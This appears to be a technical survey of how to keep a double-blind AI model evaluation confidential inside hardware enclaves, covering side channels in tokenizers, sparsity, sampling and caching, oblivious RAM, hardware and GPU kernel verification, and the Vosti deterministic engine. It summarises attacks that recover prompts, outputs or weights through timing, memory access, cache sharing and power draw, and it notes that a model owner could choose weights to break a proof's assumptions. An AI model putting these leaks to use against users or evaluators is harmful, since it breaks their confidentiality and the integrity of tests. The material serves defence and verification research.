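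The scoring program could satisfy every property proved so far and still leak the test questions to the host through its memory accesses or timing. If the model owner runs the host, they could learn the questions, which would compromise the test.

*Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, September 2026) shows that converting fragment numbers back to text causes a similar leak. The program looks up each generated fragment in a table, at a position that depends on the fragment. The attacker was an ordinary program on the same laptop or desktop, sharing a processor core with the model. It recovered text close in meaning to the real output across several models and two widely used libraries. The attack did not target an enclave, but an enclave's host has far more control over the machine than an ordinary program does.

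A multiple-choice test can avoid both tables. If the model owner shares the tokenizer, the evaluator can run it on its own computer and upload the fragment numbers, padded to a fixed length. The scoring program can then compare the model's scores for "A", "B", "C" and "D" without producing any text. The one remaining lookup is in the model's *embedding table*, where each fragment number selects the row of numbers that represents that fragment.

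### Where a transformer is regular and where it isn't

Most of a transformer's computation is multiplying large, dense matrices. The architecture fixes the number of rows and columns the loops run over, and the program reads every weight in the same order whatever its value. These stages therefore satisfy the constant-time condition by construction, except that the duration of certain multiplications can depend on their operands. Memory access or timing can also depend on secret values in table lookups, a few mathematical functions, and optimisations that save time by skipping work.

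| Stage | What depends on a secret | Fix | Cost of the fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokenizer | Addresses in two tables | Tokenize before upload, or use oblivious RAM | With oblivious RAM, from nothing to about twice the wait for the first token |
| Embedding table | The row for each token | Read every row, use oblivious RAM, or compute the row from a hash | For a full read, the whole table per token |
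| Dense matrix products | Nothing, apart from unusual operands | None | None |
| Activation functions | Branches on the neuron's sum | Branch-free formula | 88 or 108 cycles per call on a microcontroller |
| Subnormal numbers | Duration of a multiplication | Round them to zero, or use fixed-time arithmetic | Slight loss of precision, or slower arithmetic |
| Skipping inactive neurons | Which weights the program reads | Read them all | The saving, 32% of the computation in one model |
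| Expert routing | Which parts of the model run | Run all of them and mask the results | Total experts divided by experts used |
| Sampling | Branches on the probabilities | Go through the whole vocabulary | One pass per token |
| Cache reuse | Whether two prompts begin alike | Reuse only public text | Repeated computation |
| Speculative decoding | How many guesses the model accepts | Turn it off | The speedup |
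| Early stopping and output length | Number of steps | Always run to the cap | The cap divided by the average length |

**Activation functions.** Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues (2026, *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers*) replaced the sigmoid, tanh and two related functions with a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and one division. The formula is inaccurate for very large or very small inputs, so the code uses a mask to select the right limit for them, as in the table scan. On an Arm microcontroller, each function in a set of three took 88 cycles for every input they tried, and each in a set of five took 108. They report that the approximations also ran faster than the standard library. Random delays, an alternative defence, did not stop a statistical attack on the timing.

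**Subnormal numbers** are so close to zero that the processor stores them in a special format. Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues (2026) report in *MammothDP* that multiplying them on one Intel Core i7 could take more than 200 cycles instead of 4. A processor setting can round them to zero, but the enclave must choose it itself each time it starts running. Spielman and colleagues cite an attack in which the host picked the floating-point settings for an SGX enclave and recovered the weights of a toy network.

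**Inactive neurons.** In many models, a large share of neurons output zero for any given token, and some software saves time by not reading their outgoing weights. Which weights it reads then depends on the text. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, August 2026) exploited this leak against a language model running on CPUs in an Intel TDX virtual machine. Observing only 100 neurons in the first layer, at most 0.028% of the total, was enough to recover prompts and responses almost word for word. The recovered text had a BLEU score, which measures overlap with the original, above 0.95 out of 1, and the victim ran only 3.7% to 7.2% slower.

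Their attacker needs a copy of the model's weights. In a double-blind evaluation, a model owner who runs the host has one.

**Expert routing.** A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Weiss and colleagues review attacks that have used this choice to infer the text. Running every expert on every token removes this dependence on the text, but if four of 64 experts are normally active, those layers would do 16 times as much work.

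A typical sampler draws a random number and adds up the list of probabilities until their sum passes it, so the number of steps reveals the chosen token. The sampler can avoid this leak by always going to the end of the list and using a mask to keep the answer. The scoring program doesn't need to sample, since it can take the largest of four numbers without branching.

**Prompt caching and speculative decoding.** Serving software often saves intermediate results for a prompt and reuses them when another prompt starts the same way. A faster response then reveals that the two prompts share a beginning. The scoring program can safely reuse results for public instructions that precede every question. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects each one, so the speed of generation depends on the text. Speculative decoding doesn't speed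 up one-letter answers, so the parties can switch it off.

**Output length.** If the model writes out its reasoning, the host can count the steps it takes on each question. The release gate's fixed deadline hides only the total time. To hide the number of steps, the engine has to run to its token limit on every question and discard the surplus. If answers average 40 tokens and the limit is 200, the engine generates five times as many tokens as it needs.

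### Oblivious RAM, and when a plain scan is enough

*Oblivious RAM* hides which entry of a large table a program reads without reading the whole table each time. The version that Lee and colleagues use works as follows:

1. The program shuffles the table's entries, together with some dummy entries, in a secret order.
2. To look something up, it first scans a short list, the *stash*, of entries it has already fetched.
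3. If the entry is not in the stash, the program reads its shuffled position. If it is, the program reads an unused dummy instead.
4. When the stash is full, the program shuffles everything again in a new order.

The host sees one full scan of the stash and one read from a random-looking position that the program has not touched since the last shuffle. The proof has to show that two different lookups produce traces whose probability distributions no efficient algorithm can tell apart, as with encrypted messages. It cannot show that the traces themselves are equal, because the two lookups read different positions for a fixed secret order.

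A naive version of the shuffling made the tokenizer 114 times slower. Another design stores the table as a tree, which spreads out the shuffling work but requires reading a whole path from root to leaf on each lookup. It made the tokenizer 19 times slower and roughly tripled the wait for the model's first token.

OTRO, the system by Lee and colleagues, keeps several copies of the tokenizer's tables, each in its own secret order, and reshuffles used copies in the background while a fresh one serves lookups. This works because the tables never change. It enlarges the stash from several hundred entries to 16,000 or more, so that reshuffles are rare. It also lets the GPU start on the beginning of a prompt while the CPU tokenizes the rest, which hides most of the remaining delay.

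They tested it in an Intel TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. For prompts of 100,000 words, three of the four models produced their first token 2% to 4% sooner than with an ordinary tokenizer, which did not overlap its work with the GPU's. For 2,000-word prompts, the wait was 1.8 to 2.1 times as long, though still only about a quarter of a second. The fourth model, Gemma-3-4B, was 1.4 to 1.9 times slower even on long prompts, because the GPU consumed text faster than the CPU could reshuffle. The extra copies took 1.2 to 2.4 GB of memory.

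The number of lookups also depends on the text. Identifying one prompt in a collection of 20,000 real prompts takes 14.3 bits. The prompt's length alone leaked 8.75 bits, and the lookup count leaked another 3.94. Rounding the count up with dummy lookups reduced its leak to 0.01 bits and added at most 92 milliseconds per prompt. The length still leaks, so an evaluator has to pad the questions.

If nobody is waiting for a test's results, the program could scan both tables in full for every lookup. A scan needs no secret order, stash or argument about probabilities, so it is much easier to prove correct. The two tables for Llama 3.1 have about 408,000 entries of 16 bytes each, or 6.5 MB in total. With OTRO's roughly 15.5 lookups per token, 1,000 questions of 200 tokens would require reading about 20 TB, which takes under four minutes at 100 GB per second.

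Tailored designs can also be much faster than general-purpose oblivious RAM in training. *TENNOR* (Qu, Ateniese and colleagues, 2026) trains networks whose last layer has up to hundreds of thousands of neurons. Ordinary training software uses hash tables to find the few neurons that matter for each input, and the table accesses reveal something about the input. TENNOR makes those accesses oblivious and needs only one hash table, compared with about 50 in earlier systems. In a TDX virtual machine, it was 13 to 470 times faster than a version built on a standard oblivious RAM, and cut one run from 208 hours to about 26 minutes.

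The basic version hides the values of the input features but not which of them are zero. Accessing every feature hides that too and adds at most 0.07% to the running time.

### Proofs, tests and what compilers do

Lee et al. and Qu et al. both give pen-and-paper proofs that their algorithms are secure for all inputs. Qu et al. explicitly make no claim about the compiled program, and OTRO's code still contains one comparison that branches on a secret, which their observer can't see but an observer that watches branches could.

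A correct compiler only has to preserve a program's results, so it may turn a mask into a branch if that runs faster, or a branch into a mask. In the SGX study, the same source code for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, became branch-free instructions when the compiler optimised for size and a conditional jump when it did not optimise. On the microcontroller, Tyvodar and colleagues found that the ordinary C++ way to choose between two values compiled safely for ReLU but not for the other functions, so they wrote explicit masks for those. They warn that optimising the whole program at link time could still undo the masks.

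A verified compiler can rule this out with an extra proof that if two runs of the source program have equal traces, the same two runs of the compiled program do too. Researchers have proved this for a modified version of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Most inference software is compiled with other compilers, and much of it is hand-tuned vector code.

The alternative is to test the binary. MammothDP trains decision trees on sensitive records, such as health data, inside an enclave. It provides differential privacy by adding random noise so that the model reveals little about any one person. Kirschte and colleagues show that timing can break this guarantee. They trained 500 models on each of two tiny datasets that differed by one record, with a privacy setting that should have limited an attacker to almost pure guesswork. An attacker who looked only at the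 running time could identify 29% of the models trained with the extra record, while wrongly flagging 0.2% of the others. At that error rate, the privacy setting should have limited the attacker to identifying about 0.22%.

Their constant-time version loops over every record for every tree and masks out those that do not belong. It evaluates every decision in a tree instead of following one path, and it replaces ordinary arithmetic on secrets with a fixed-time library. They checked the compiled program with Microwalk, which runs a binary on many inputs and compares the recorded traces. This tests what the compiler actually produced, but it can miss a leak that none of the inputs trigger.

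| Work | What it covers | Evidence | All inputs | Compiled code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lee and colleagues | Table lookups in a tokenizer | Proof on paper | Yes | No |
| Qu and colleagues | Training with a very wide layer | Proof on paper | Yes | No |
| Kirschte and colleagues | Training decision trees | Tests with Microwalk | No | Yes |
| Tyvodar and colleagues | Five activation functions | Cycle counts on one chip | No | Yes |

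The best evidence for the scoring program would be a static proof about the binary itself. *Moat* comes close by checking machine code, but it permits branches on secrets.

Some leaks can't be removed entirely. Under differential privacy, the attacker may compare a dataset with one that has an extra record, and a longer dataset takes longer to process. Kirschte and colleagues therefore pad the data to a randomly chosen length, and prove a bound on how much the running time reveals instead of showing that it reveals nothing. The scoring program is easier to protect because its number of questions is public.

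MammothDP also records each input before the computation starts, in storage that the host can't roll back. After a crash, it will rerun only that input, with the same random numbers. An earlier system updated its privacy budget after the computation finished, so a host could let the computation run, note the timings, kill the enclave before the update and start again, as often as it liked. The scoring enclave should likewise count a run before the model receives the first question. Counting it just before releasing the score would protect the score but let the host collect unlimited traces.

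### What the hardware has to promise

The constant-time condition is useful only if the processor's timing really does depend on nothing beyond the trace. Speculative execution is the best-known violation. Processors guess the outcome of a branch and carry on before they know whether the guess was right. Consider this line, where `x` holds 1,000 public numbers and the answer key comes next in memory:

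```
if i < 1000: y = table[x[i]]
```

The program never reads the key, but when `i` is 1,000, the processor may wrongly guess that the condition holds, read the first letter of the key, and use it as an index into `table`. It then discards the result, but the cache still contains the entry it fetched. The ordinary trace is the same for every key, so the code counts as constant-time even though it leaks. A proof can account for this by adding to the trace every access that a wrong guess could cause. The programmer then has to change the code until the proof succeeds, for example by inserting an instruction that makes the processor wait for the comparison.

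Interrupts can leak a secret even when both paths through the code take the same time. *Provably Secure Isolation for Interruptible Enclaved Execution on Small Microprocessors* (Busi, Noorman and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a password check whose two outcomes take 18 and 16 cycles. Padding the shorter path with two idle instructions makes both take 18. However, the processor finishes its current instruction before it responds to an interrupt. Where the paths split, the correct password leads to a four-cycle instruction and a wrong one to a one-cycle instruction, so a host that interrupts at that moment and times the response can tell whether the password was correct.

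Busi and colleagues redesigned interrupt handling for Sancus, a research processor with enclaves, and proved that if attackers can't tell two enclave programs apart without interrupts, they can't with interrupts either. The 18-versus-16-cycle leak would remain, because it exists without interrupts too. The design relies on every instruction taking a predictable number of cycles, which is realistic for a 16-bit microcontroller but not for a server chip. Even on a microcontroller, the proof's model may differ from the device. *Bridging the Gap* (2024), a later analysis of Sancus, cites a 2022 study by Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens on the insecurity of provably secure embedded enclaves.

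A stronger result covers the circuit design of a whole processor. In *Specification and Verification of Strong Timing Isolation of Hardware Enclaves*, Lau, Bourgeat and colleagues (2024) built a small multicore processor that uses RISC-V, an open instruction set, and proved in Coq that enclaves on it can't affect each other's timing. Their specification models each enclave as running on a separate machine, connected to the others only through a declared interface. When a core switches enclaves, a new machine replaces the old one, and only explicitly listed state carries over. The processor is secure if its communication with the outside world matches that of these separate machines in every cycle.

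With this definition, nobody needs to list the possible side channels. Separate machines share no caches or branch predictors, so a proof of equivalence rules out leaks through those components and through any that researchers haven't thought of. The real processor achieves this equivalence by giving each core fixed turns at the memory and erasing leftover state at every switch. The specification is 280 lines long, and the proof for the version with caches is about 17,750. Coq checks the overall argument and relies on the solver Z3 for facts about single clock cycles.

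Lau and colleagues leave it to the programmer to prevent leaks through the program's own behaviour. An enclave that runs longer when an answer is right still leaks, and so does one that leaves a secret in a register when it exits. Combining their theorem with constant-time code is still not quite enough, because the time needed to erase a cache can depend on what the program did. Padding the erasure to a fixed number of cycles would solve that but would make the system somewhat slower. Their attacker is another enclave on the same chip, and they ran their research prototype processor in simulation.

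Commercial server chips have no comparable proof. Intel tells SGX developers to write code that avoids secret-dependent memory accesses. AEX-Notify, an optional feature on newer chips, is designed to stop hosts from interrupting an enclave after every instruction, but it does not hide page faults. According to Spielman and colleagues, researchers have also demonstrated this kind of interruption on AMD SEV and Intel TDX.

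### GPUs and physical measurements

The evidence about GPUs is thin. NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential mode that extends the enclave's protection to the GPU's memory. Lee and colleagues assume that the link to the CPU is encrypted and that the host can't see which GPU addresses a program reads, because the memory is in the same package as the processor. If both assumptions hold, the dense products and even the embedding lookup are safe on the GPU. But the host can presumably still see when data crosses the link and how much, which would reveal the number of steps in an answer. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) lists side-channel leakage from models that generate text token by token among the open problems of confidential computing.

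Moving irregular code to the GPU is not a general solution, because GPUs are slow at code that keeps branching in different directions. When Lee and colleagues moved the tokenizer to the GPU, it ran 632 times slower.

None of these theorems covers physical measurements. A chip's power consumption depends on the values it handles, which the leakage trace omits. The table scan reads the same addresses for every secret index, but the bits in its masks differ, and a power meter could in principle detect the difference. *Guess My Weight* (2026) describes an attack that recovers a 32-bit neural-network weight from power measurements, and *Double Strike* (2026) cites physical attacks on networks running on CPUs, GPUs and programmable chips. Recording values in the trace would not help, because no program that computes with secrets could then satisfy the condition. The parties have to rely on locked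 server rooms and on hardware built to resist such measurements, which is a problem when the model owner also runs the data centre.

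## Extending proofs to whole inference engines

The scoring proof treats the model as a routine, `answer`, that always returns the same option for the same weights and question. Ordinary inference software does not meet this condition, because its answer to one question can depend on which other questions the GPU is processing at the same time. The score may therefore not be a fixed function of W and T.

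### What makes an inference engine hard to verify

An inference engine processes many requests at once, because a GPU works most efficiently on large matrices. At each step, its scheduler chooses which requests to include. It may split a long prompt into chunks, and it often uses different code for reading the prompt (*prefill*) and generating the answer one token at a time (*decode*). The engine keeps intermediate results for each token in a *KV cache* (for "keys and values"), so that later tokens can use them. Requests that begin with the same text can share cache entries, and the engine evicts entries when memory runs short.

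These decisions should affect only speed, but they also affect results because a computer rounds after every floating-point operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, since the format can't store 100,000,001. Subtracting before adding gives 1. GPU programs, called *kernels*, add long lists of numbers in pieces, and many choose the pieces based on the batch's shape. A different batch can therefore change the last bits of a result, and occasionally the model's answer.

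Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, measured how often the output bits change in two production engines, vLLM and SGLang. They ran the same prompts alone and in batches, whole and in chunks, and with and without a shared cache. They also compared generating a token with reading the same token as part of a prompt. In each comparison, they checked whether the *logits*, the scores the model gives every possible next token, matched bit for bit. Both engines offer a mode meant to prevent such differences, and each mode can use either of two kernels for attention, the step in which a token draws on earlier ones.

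| Engine and mode | Llama 3.1 8B, matches out of 784 | Gemma 3 4B, matches out of 784 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| vLLM, default | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 209 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 784 | 447 |
| SGLang, default | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 291 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 402 | 338 |
| Vosti | 784 | 784 |

A mode that is reliable for one model can fail for another. Qin and colleagues caution that a mismatch is not necessarily a bug for the mode's intended use, but it is a problem for the scoring theorem. Suppose tests T and T′ get the same score when the model answers each question alone. Question 1 is longer in T′, which changes the shape of the batch and alters the model's answer to question 2, where two options were nearly tied. The program then reports different scores for T and T′, so the model owner's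 formula is false even though the code contains no deliberate leak.

The rest of the software is hard to verify for other reasons. A kernel runs many threads at once, and the result can depend on which thread reaches a memory location first. *WarpGuard* (2026), a proposal for attesting GPU programs, points out that PyTorch can generate kernels while the program runs. A check of the installed files would miss those kernels. GPUs also lack the hardware protection that stops a CPU program from writing new instructions into memory and running them. Some of the fastest matrix code is in libraries that outsiders can't inspect, such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS.

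All of this runs on an operating system. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 models in both kinds of Intel enclave, TDX and SGX. With TDX, the parties had to trust a complete Linux system and its services. With SGX, they could instead use Gramine, a thin layer that intercepts the program's system calls, but calls that Gramine did not fully implement could slow the program considerably.

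### Vosti's definition of deterministic inference

Qin and colleagues built Vosti, an engine with vLLM's general design, so they could prove it deterministic. Their definition of determinism compares two executions, as noninterference does.

An execution is a sequence of engine steps. At each step, the engine outputs a pair, the logits and the chosen token, for zero or more requests. Let view(r, X) be the ordered list of pairs that request r gets during execution X. The list leaves out r's identifier, its place in the batch, the steps at which r got nothing, and everything that other requests got. Let C be the configuration, which includes the weights, number formats, and relevant details of the hardware and software.

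An engine is deterministic if, for every two finite executions X and X′ with the same C, and every two requests r and r′ with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state,

view(r, X) is a prefix of view(r′, X′), or view(r′, X′) is a prefix of view(r, X).

The sampler state holds whatever the engine uses to pick tokens at random. The definition uses prefixes instead of equality because one execution may stop earlier than the other. Wherever both executions have produced an output, the bits must be the same. The definition does not mention batches or caches, so it also applies to engines that have neither.

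### The proof about the scheduler and the cache

Qin and colleagues wrote the engine in Rust and verified it with Verus, the proof tool also used to check the AMD security module. Verus does not model the GPU's arithmetic. The proof represents each GPU operation K as an *uninterpreted function* f_K, whose only known property is that equal inputs give equal outputs. The scoring proof treats `answer` the same way.

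Forward(C, h) chains these functions together to give the logits for a token history h, starting from an empty cache. The proof rests on an invariant about the cache. Every entry that the engine might use, at position p of some sequence of tokens, must equal

f_KV(C, tokens, p),

the value that a fresh computation on the first p + 1 tokens would give. The engine preserves this invariant at each stage of its work:

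1. **Start.** The cache is empty, so the invariant holds.
2. **Reuse.** The engine looks for reusable cache pages by hash, then compares the actual tokens, their depth in the text and the page that came before. A hash collision therefore can't make it reuse the wrong page. Because the tokens match, the reused values are the ones that the new request would have computed for itself.
3. **Computation.** Given correct cached values, the kernels return the same logits and new cache values as a fresh computation. Verus takes this as an assumption about the kernels.
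4. **Writing.** New values go into slots that belong to one request. Shared pages never change, so no other request's values do either.
5. **Eviction.** The engine removes a page only if no live request or later page depends on it.

By induction, whenever the engine outputs logits for a request, they equal Forward(C, history), where the history is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. This theorem is about single runs, but it implies determinism. Two requests with the same prompt start with equal histories, so they get equal logits. The sampler then picks the same token for both, which keeps the histories equal for the next step.

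### The proof about the kernels

The other half of the work shows that a GPU kernel returns f_K, whatever else is in the batch. Qin and colleagues wrote their kernels in a restricted subset of Triton, a language for GPU programs, and built an analyser that compares two invocations of the same kernel.

Suppose a kernel multiplies a matrix a, with one row per token, by the weights b to give c. Its contract relates two invocations that use the same b, one with M rows and the other with a single row. If row x of the batch's a equals the single row, then row x of the batch's c equals the other invocation's output, bit for bit. The contract makes no assumption about the batch's other rows.

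The analyser pairs up the operations that affect row x in both invocations. It checks that they are the same operations in the same order, then works backward from the output to find which inputs affect it. The solver Z3 proves the facts about indices, for example that both loops run the same number of times. The loop counts match because Vosti chooses the size of the pieces from the fixed dimensions of the weights, never from M.

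The proof for attention needs an extra step. A token may use only earlier tokens, so the kernel masks out later ones. If the batch contains a longer request, the loop also processes pieces that are fully masked for the shorter one. In vLLM's batch-invariant Triton code, such a piece can replace a running maximum of minus infinity with 0, which changes later rounding. Vosti's kernel leaves its state unchanged when a piece is fully masked, so the analyser can show that the extra iterations change no bits. The waiting rule of relational program logic serves the same purpose.

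The engine has 14,043 lines of code, 876 lines of specification and 64,952 lines of proof, or about 4.6 lines of proof per line of code. Verus checks it in 53 seconds on a 64-core machine. The kernels have 3,028 lines and need 500 lines of annotations but no handwritten proof. However, the analyser has 17,182 unverified lines, more than five times as many as the kernels it checks. The parties would also have to trust the Triton compiler, the GPU and the hand-translated contracts that join the two proofs.

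The attention proof assumes that certain numbers are finite, and nothing checks this at run time. Multiplying a masked value by zero normally removes it, but infinity times zero gives "not a number", which would spread to the result. Honestly chosen weights should rarely cause this, but a model owner could try to choose W so that it happens. The assumption therefore matters more in an adversarial setting than it did for Qin and colleagues.

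### Tests and speed

Qin and colleagues also tested Vosti, partly to support the assumptions about the compiler and the GPU. They ran 784 comparisons for each of seven Llama and Gemma models with up to 31 billion parameters, and all 5,488 matched.

On one NVIDIA H200 GPU, Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes. In a simulated session of long agent conversations, it was 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast as those modes, but slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and the default modes of both engines. Prefill was slower than in either engine because Vosti cuts matrices into small pieces that suit decoding. This would slow the scoring program, since reading a question and producing one letter is nearly all prefill.

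Vosti runs on a single GPU and does not support mixture-of-experts models. Some mixture-of-experts models limit how many tokens each expert takes, so one request's tokens can displace another's. The model in the 2026 double-blind pilot also ran on one GPU, so the single-GPU limit is less serious than it sounds.

### What determinism gives for confidentiality

Qin and colleagues' definition implies a confidentiality result, although they do not present Vosti as one. If one request stays the same across two executions while every other user's prompt changes, the definition requires the unchanged request to get the same logits and tokens, as far as both executions go. The other prompts therefore cannot affect the content of its answer. This is noninterference between requests for an observer who sees only one request's logits and tokens.

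Some engines reuse cached values for a passage of text wherever it appears in a prompt. Qin and colleagues cite HijackKV, an attack that uses this kind of reuse to carry an attacker's text into another user's request. In Vosti, a cached value is valid only after exactly the same preceding tokens, which rules out this class of attack.

An engine with this property can process all 1,000 of the scoring program's questions together and still answer each one as if it were alone. Without it, the parties had to reset the engine after every question. However, determinism satisfies only one of the four conditions that the scoring proof places on `answer`, the one about equal inputs. It does not establish that the routine finishes, that it leaves other variables unchanged, or that it sends nothing.

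An engine that copied every prompt to host memory would satisfy the definition, because the view contains only logits and tokens. Qin and colleagues note that an engine that always returned zeros would also satisfy it. The definition also compares executions with the same weights, so it does not restrict what an evaluator can learn about W.

The guarantee doesn't cover timing either. Qin and colleagues cite PromptPeek, which reconstructs other users' prompts from the order in which a server with a shared cache handles requests. The guarantee also leaves a smaller gap because it allows one list of output tokens to be a prefix of another. An engine could cut off one user's answer after a number of tokens that depended on another user's secret. For an answer of up to 200 tokens, the cut-off point could carry about 7.7 bits.

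### Proofs about GPU kernels

Researchers have verified GPU kernels for more than a decade, mainly to rule out concurrency bugs. GPUVerify (2012) proves that a kernel has no *data races*, in which two threads access the same memory location without coordinating and at least one writes to it. It also rules out *barrier divergence*, in which some threads reach a synchronisation point that others skip. *Contract-Based General-Purpose GPU Programming* (2014) describes GPUVerify's method, which records each thread's reads and writes in extra "shadow" memory and uses the Boogie verifier to prove that no conflict can occur.

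Races matter for confidentiality because a kernel with a race isn't a function of its inputs. Its result depends on which thread arrives first, and a host or another user may be able to influence the order. The proof about Vosti's engine would then fail at the step that replaces each kernel with f_K.

VerCors, another verifier, uses permissions. A thread needs full permission to write to a location and a fraction of it to read. The permissions for a location can't add up to more than one full permission, so no thread can write to it while another reads or writes it. The kernel needs annotations stating the permissions each thread holds, and language models can now write these, as *ProofWright* (2025) describes for CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPU programs.

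Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues (2026), in *KernelArmor*, extended VerCors to cover more of the features that fast kernels use, and had GPT-6 Astra write the annotations. To stop the model from changing the program, their system strips out the annotations and checks that the remaining code is identical byte for byte. They ran it on 740 samples containing 1,370 kernels:

| Outcome | Share of samples |
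| --- | --- |
| Potential bug | 78.6% |
| Proved safe for memory and threads | 11.4% |
| Inconclusive | 10.0% |

Most of the samples were machine-written kernels from a benchmark, so the bug rate is weak evidence about a mature library. A memory error can mix data that should stay apart. In one of the bugs, a kernel loaded eight numbers at a time from an array that could hold only one, so seven numbers from neighbouring memory entered the computation. Tools that check only whether an access stays inside the program's allocated memory would miss this, because the neighbouring numbers can belong to the same allocation.

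The agent succeeded much more often when it could change the kernel as well as annotate it. All 77 attempts to optimise kernels with the verifier in the loop produced a verified kernel, and together they kept 99% of the speedup that the agent achieved without verification. Writing new kernels with proof in mind therefore seems easier than verifying old ones. For calls into cuBLAS, the proofs cover only the sizes and permissions of the buffers, and assume that the library itself is correct.

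Volta, the system in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025), compares optimised machine-learning kernels with reference versions, but it treats numbers as exact, which can hide real differences. For example, exp(x)/(1 + exp(x)) and 1/(1 + exp(−x)) are algebraically equal, but in 32-bit arithmetic with x = 100, exp(x) is too large to store, so the first formula gives "not a number" and the second gives 1.

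Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, reason about 32-bit numbers directly. A fixed program translates both the PyTorch specification and the CUDA kernel into Lean. A language model then proves that the two give the same results, and VerCors checks the kernel for memory errors and races. The proofs treat functions such as the exponential as unknown but identical on both sides, so they depend on both versions using the same routine. Browne and colleagues tried this on 30 basic neural-network operations that their translator could handle.

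None of these tools proves that a kernel is constant-time. They don't model an observer who can see timing or memory addresses, so a kernel that skips zeros to save time could pass all of them. *Gerrymandering the Warp* (2026) cites Owl, a 2024 tool that looks for side-channel leaks in CUDA programs by comparing runs. Like Microwalk, Owl tests a program and proves nothing about inputs it hasn't tried.

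Proving that dense kernels are constant-time may not be hard. Vosti's analyser already compares loop ranges and branches across two invocations. A constant-time version could compare two invocations whose inputs have the same shapes but different contents, and require every branch and address to match. The result would hold for the source code, but the compiler and the GPU could still break the property.

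### What machine-written proofs have changed

The recent progress with kernels is part of a wider change in how much effort proofs take. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project took a few weeks. Such work has historically taken years of expert effort, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

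The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for *fuzzing* open-source software. A fuzz test passes an input to a library and checks that nothing goes wrong, and a fuzzer runs it on huge numbers of generated inputs. Claude turned 239 of these tests into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each theorem establishes that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

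Each theorem covers a single-threaded, statically linked RISC-V program running on a model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory. It applies only to the code that the fuzz test reaches. In some cases, Claude had to patch a bug before the theorem was true.

Smith (2026) gives the total length of the proofs in the title, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian report on the project, puts the length at about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The length does not matter to a reader, because Rocq's kernel checks every line, whereas Chatterjee and colleagues ask their readers to trust VerCors, Z3 and about 20,600 lines of their own changes.

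At four bytes per instruction, 100 MB of machine code contains about 25 million instructions. At 33 lines of proof per instruction, it would need about 830 million lines, less than five times what Claude wrote for the 123 libraries. This extrapolation is crude, since proofs may not grow in proportion to the code, but it suggests that the size of an inference engine is no longer the decisive obstacle. Threads, GPUs and closed code remain obstacles, and the October theorems involve none of them.

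The processor also matters, because SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP all run on x86 chips. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, explains how much harder these are to model than RISC-V chips. Linux programs usually rely on the C library glibc, which picks optimised routines to suit the processor. On the chip Leip's team used, its routine for comparing two strings has 316 instructions with 45 jumps, while the version in the RISC-V programs has 14 instructions with 4 jumps.

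The team started in mid-September and by 30 October had published a proof covering every run of one x86 program, from launch to exit. As far as they know, it is the first such proof for a program that includes glibc. It assumes one processor model and a single thread.

### Why memory safety is not noninterference

This program satisfies the property that Claude proved for the libraries:

```
load(T)
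write_to_host(answer_key[1])
exit normally
```

It reads and writes only its own buffers and never crashes, whatever the input. The property concerns one run at a time, so it can't rule out this leak.

Memory safety still helps protect confidentiality because many leaks start with a memory error, such as the oversized copy in the one-time-password program. A memory-safety proof can also establish much of what a confinement proof must show. If a kernel's contract permits writes only to its output buffer, a proof that the kernel satisfies the contract shows that it can't write anywhere else. The parties have to read the contract carefully, since an AI-written contract could grant more permissions than the kernel needs. The code that launches the kernel must also satisfy the contract.

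One way to extend proofs about single runs to noninterference is to apply the same proof methods to the doubled program. Another is to prove a complete description of the output. If everything the program sends to the model owner is a function of the public facts and the score, then two runs with the same public facts and the same score must look the same to the model owner. Qin and colleagues did this by proving that the logits equal Forward(C, history). This approach works well for small programs, where the description is short, and it also works for large ones if the proof can leave most of the computation uninterpreted.

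Noninterference also lacks a ready-made stock of specifications. OSS-Fuzz supplied the tests that became theorems, and "doesn't crash" means the same thing for every library, but no comparable source specifies what a program may reveal. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing assumptions. Machine-written proofs can cover secrecy when someone does this work, as Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, showed for the messaging protocol Signal. In the scoring arrangement, people still have to agree on and read the release policy and the list of what the host sees.

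### Dividing the stack

No current method covers a whole inference stack, so the parties have to choose a treatment for each part:

| Part | Treatment | Evidence for the choice | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release gate, scoring loop, run counter | Prove | The relational proof needs about 20 lines of code, and Verdeca verified similar release code in C | Compiler and verifier |
| Code that parses the uploads | Prove memory safety, then confine | EconoTimes lists 239 comparable proofs | Inputs over 64 MB, x86 |
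| Tokenizer and embedding lookup | Rewrite | Oblivious tokenizers add little delay to long prompts | Compiled code |
| Scheduler and KV cache | Remove, or rewrite and prove | Qin and colleagues verified 14,043 lines | Timing |
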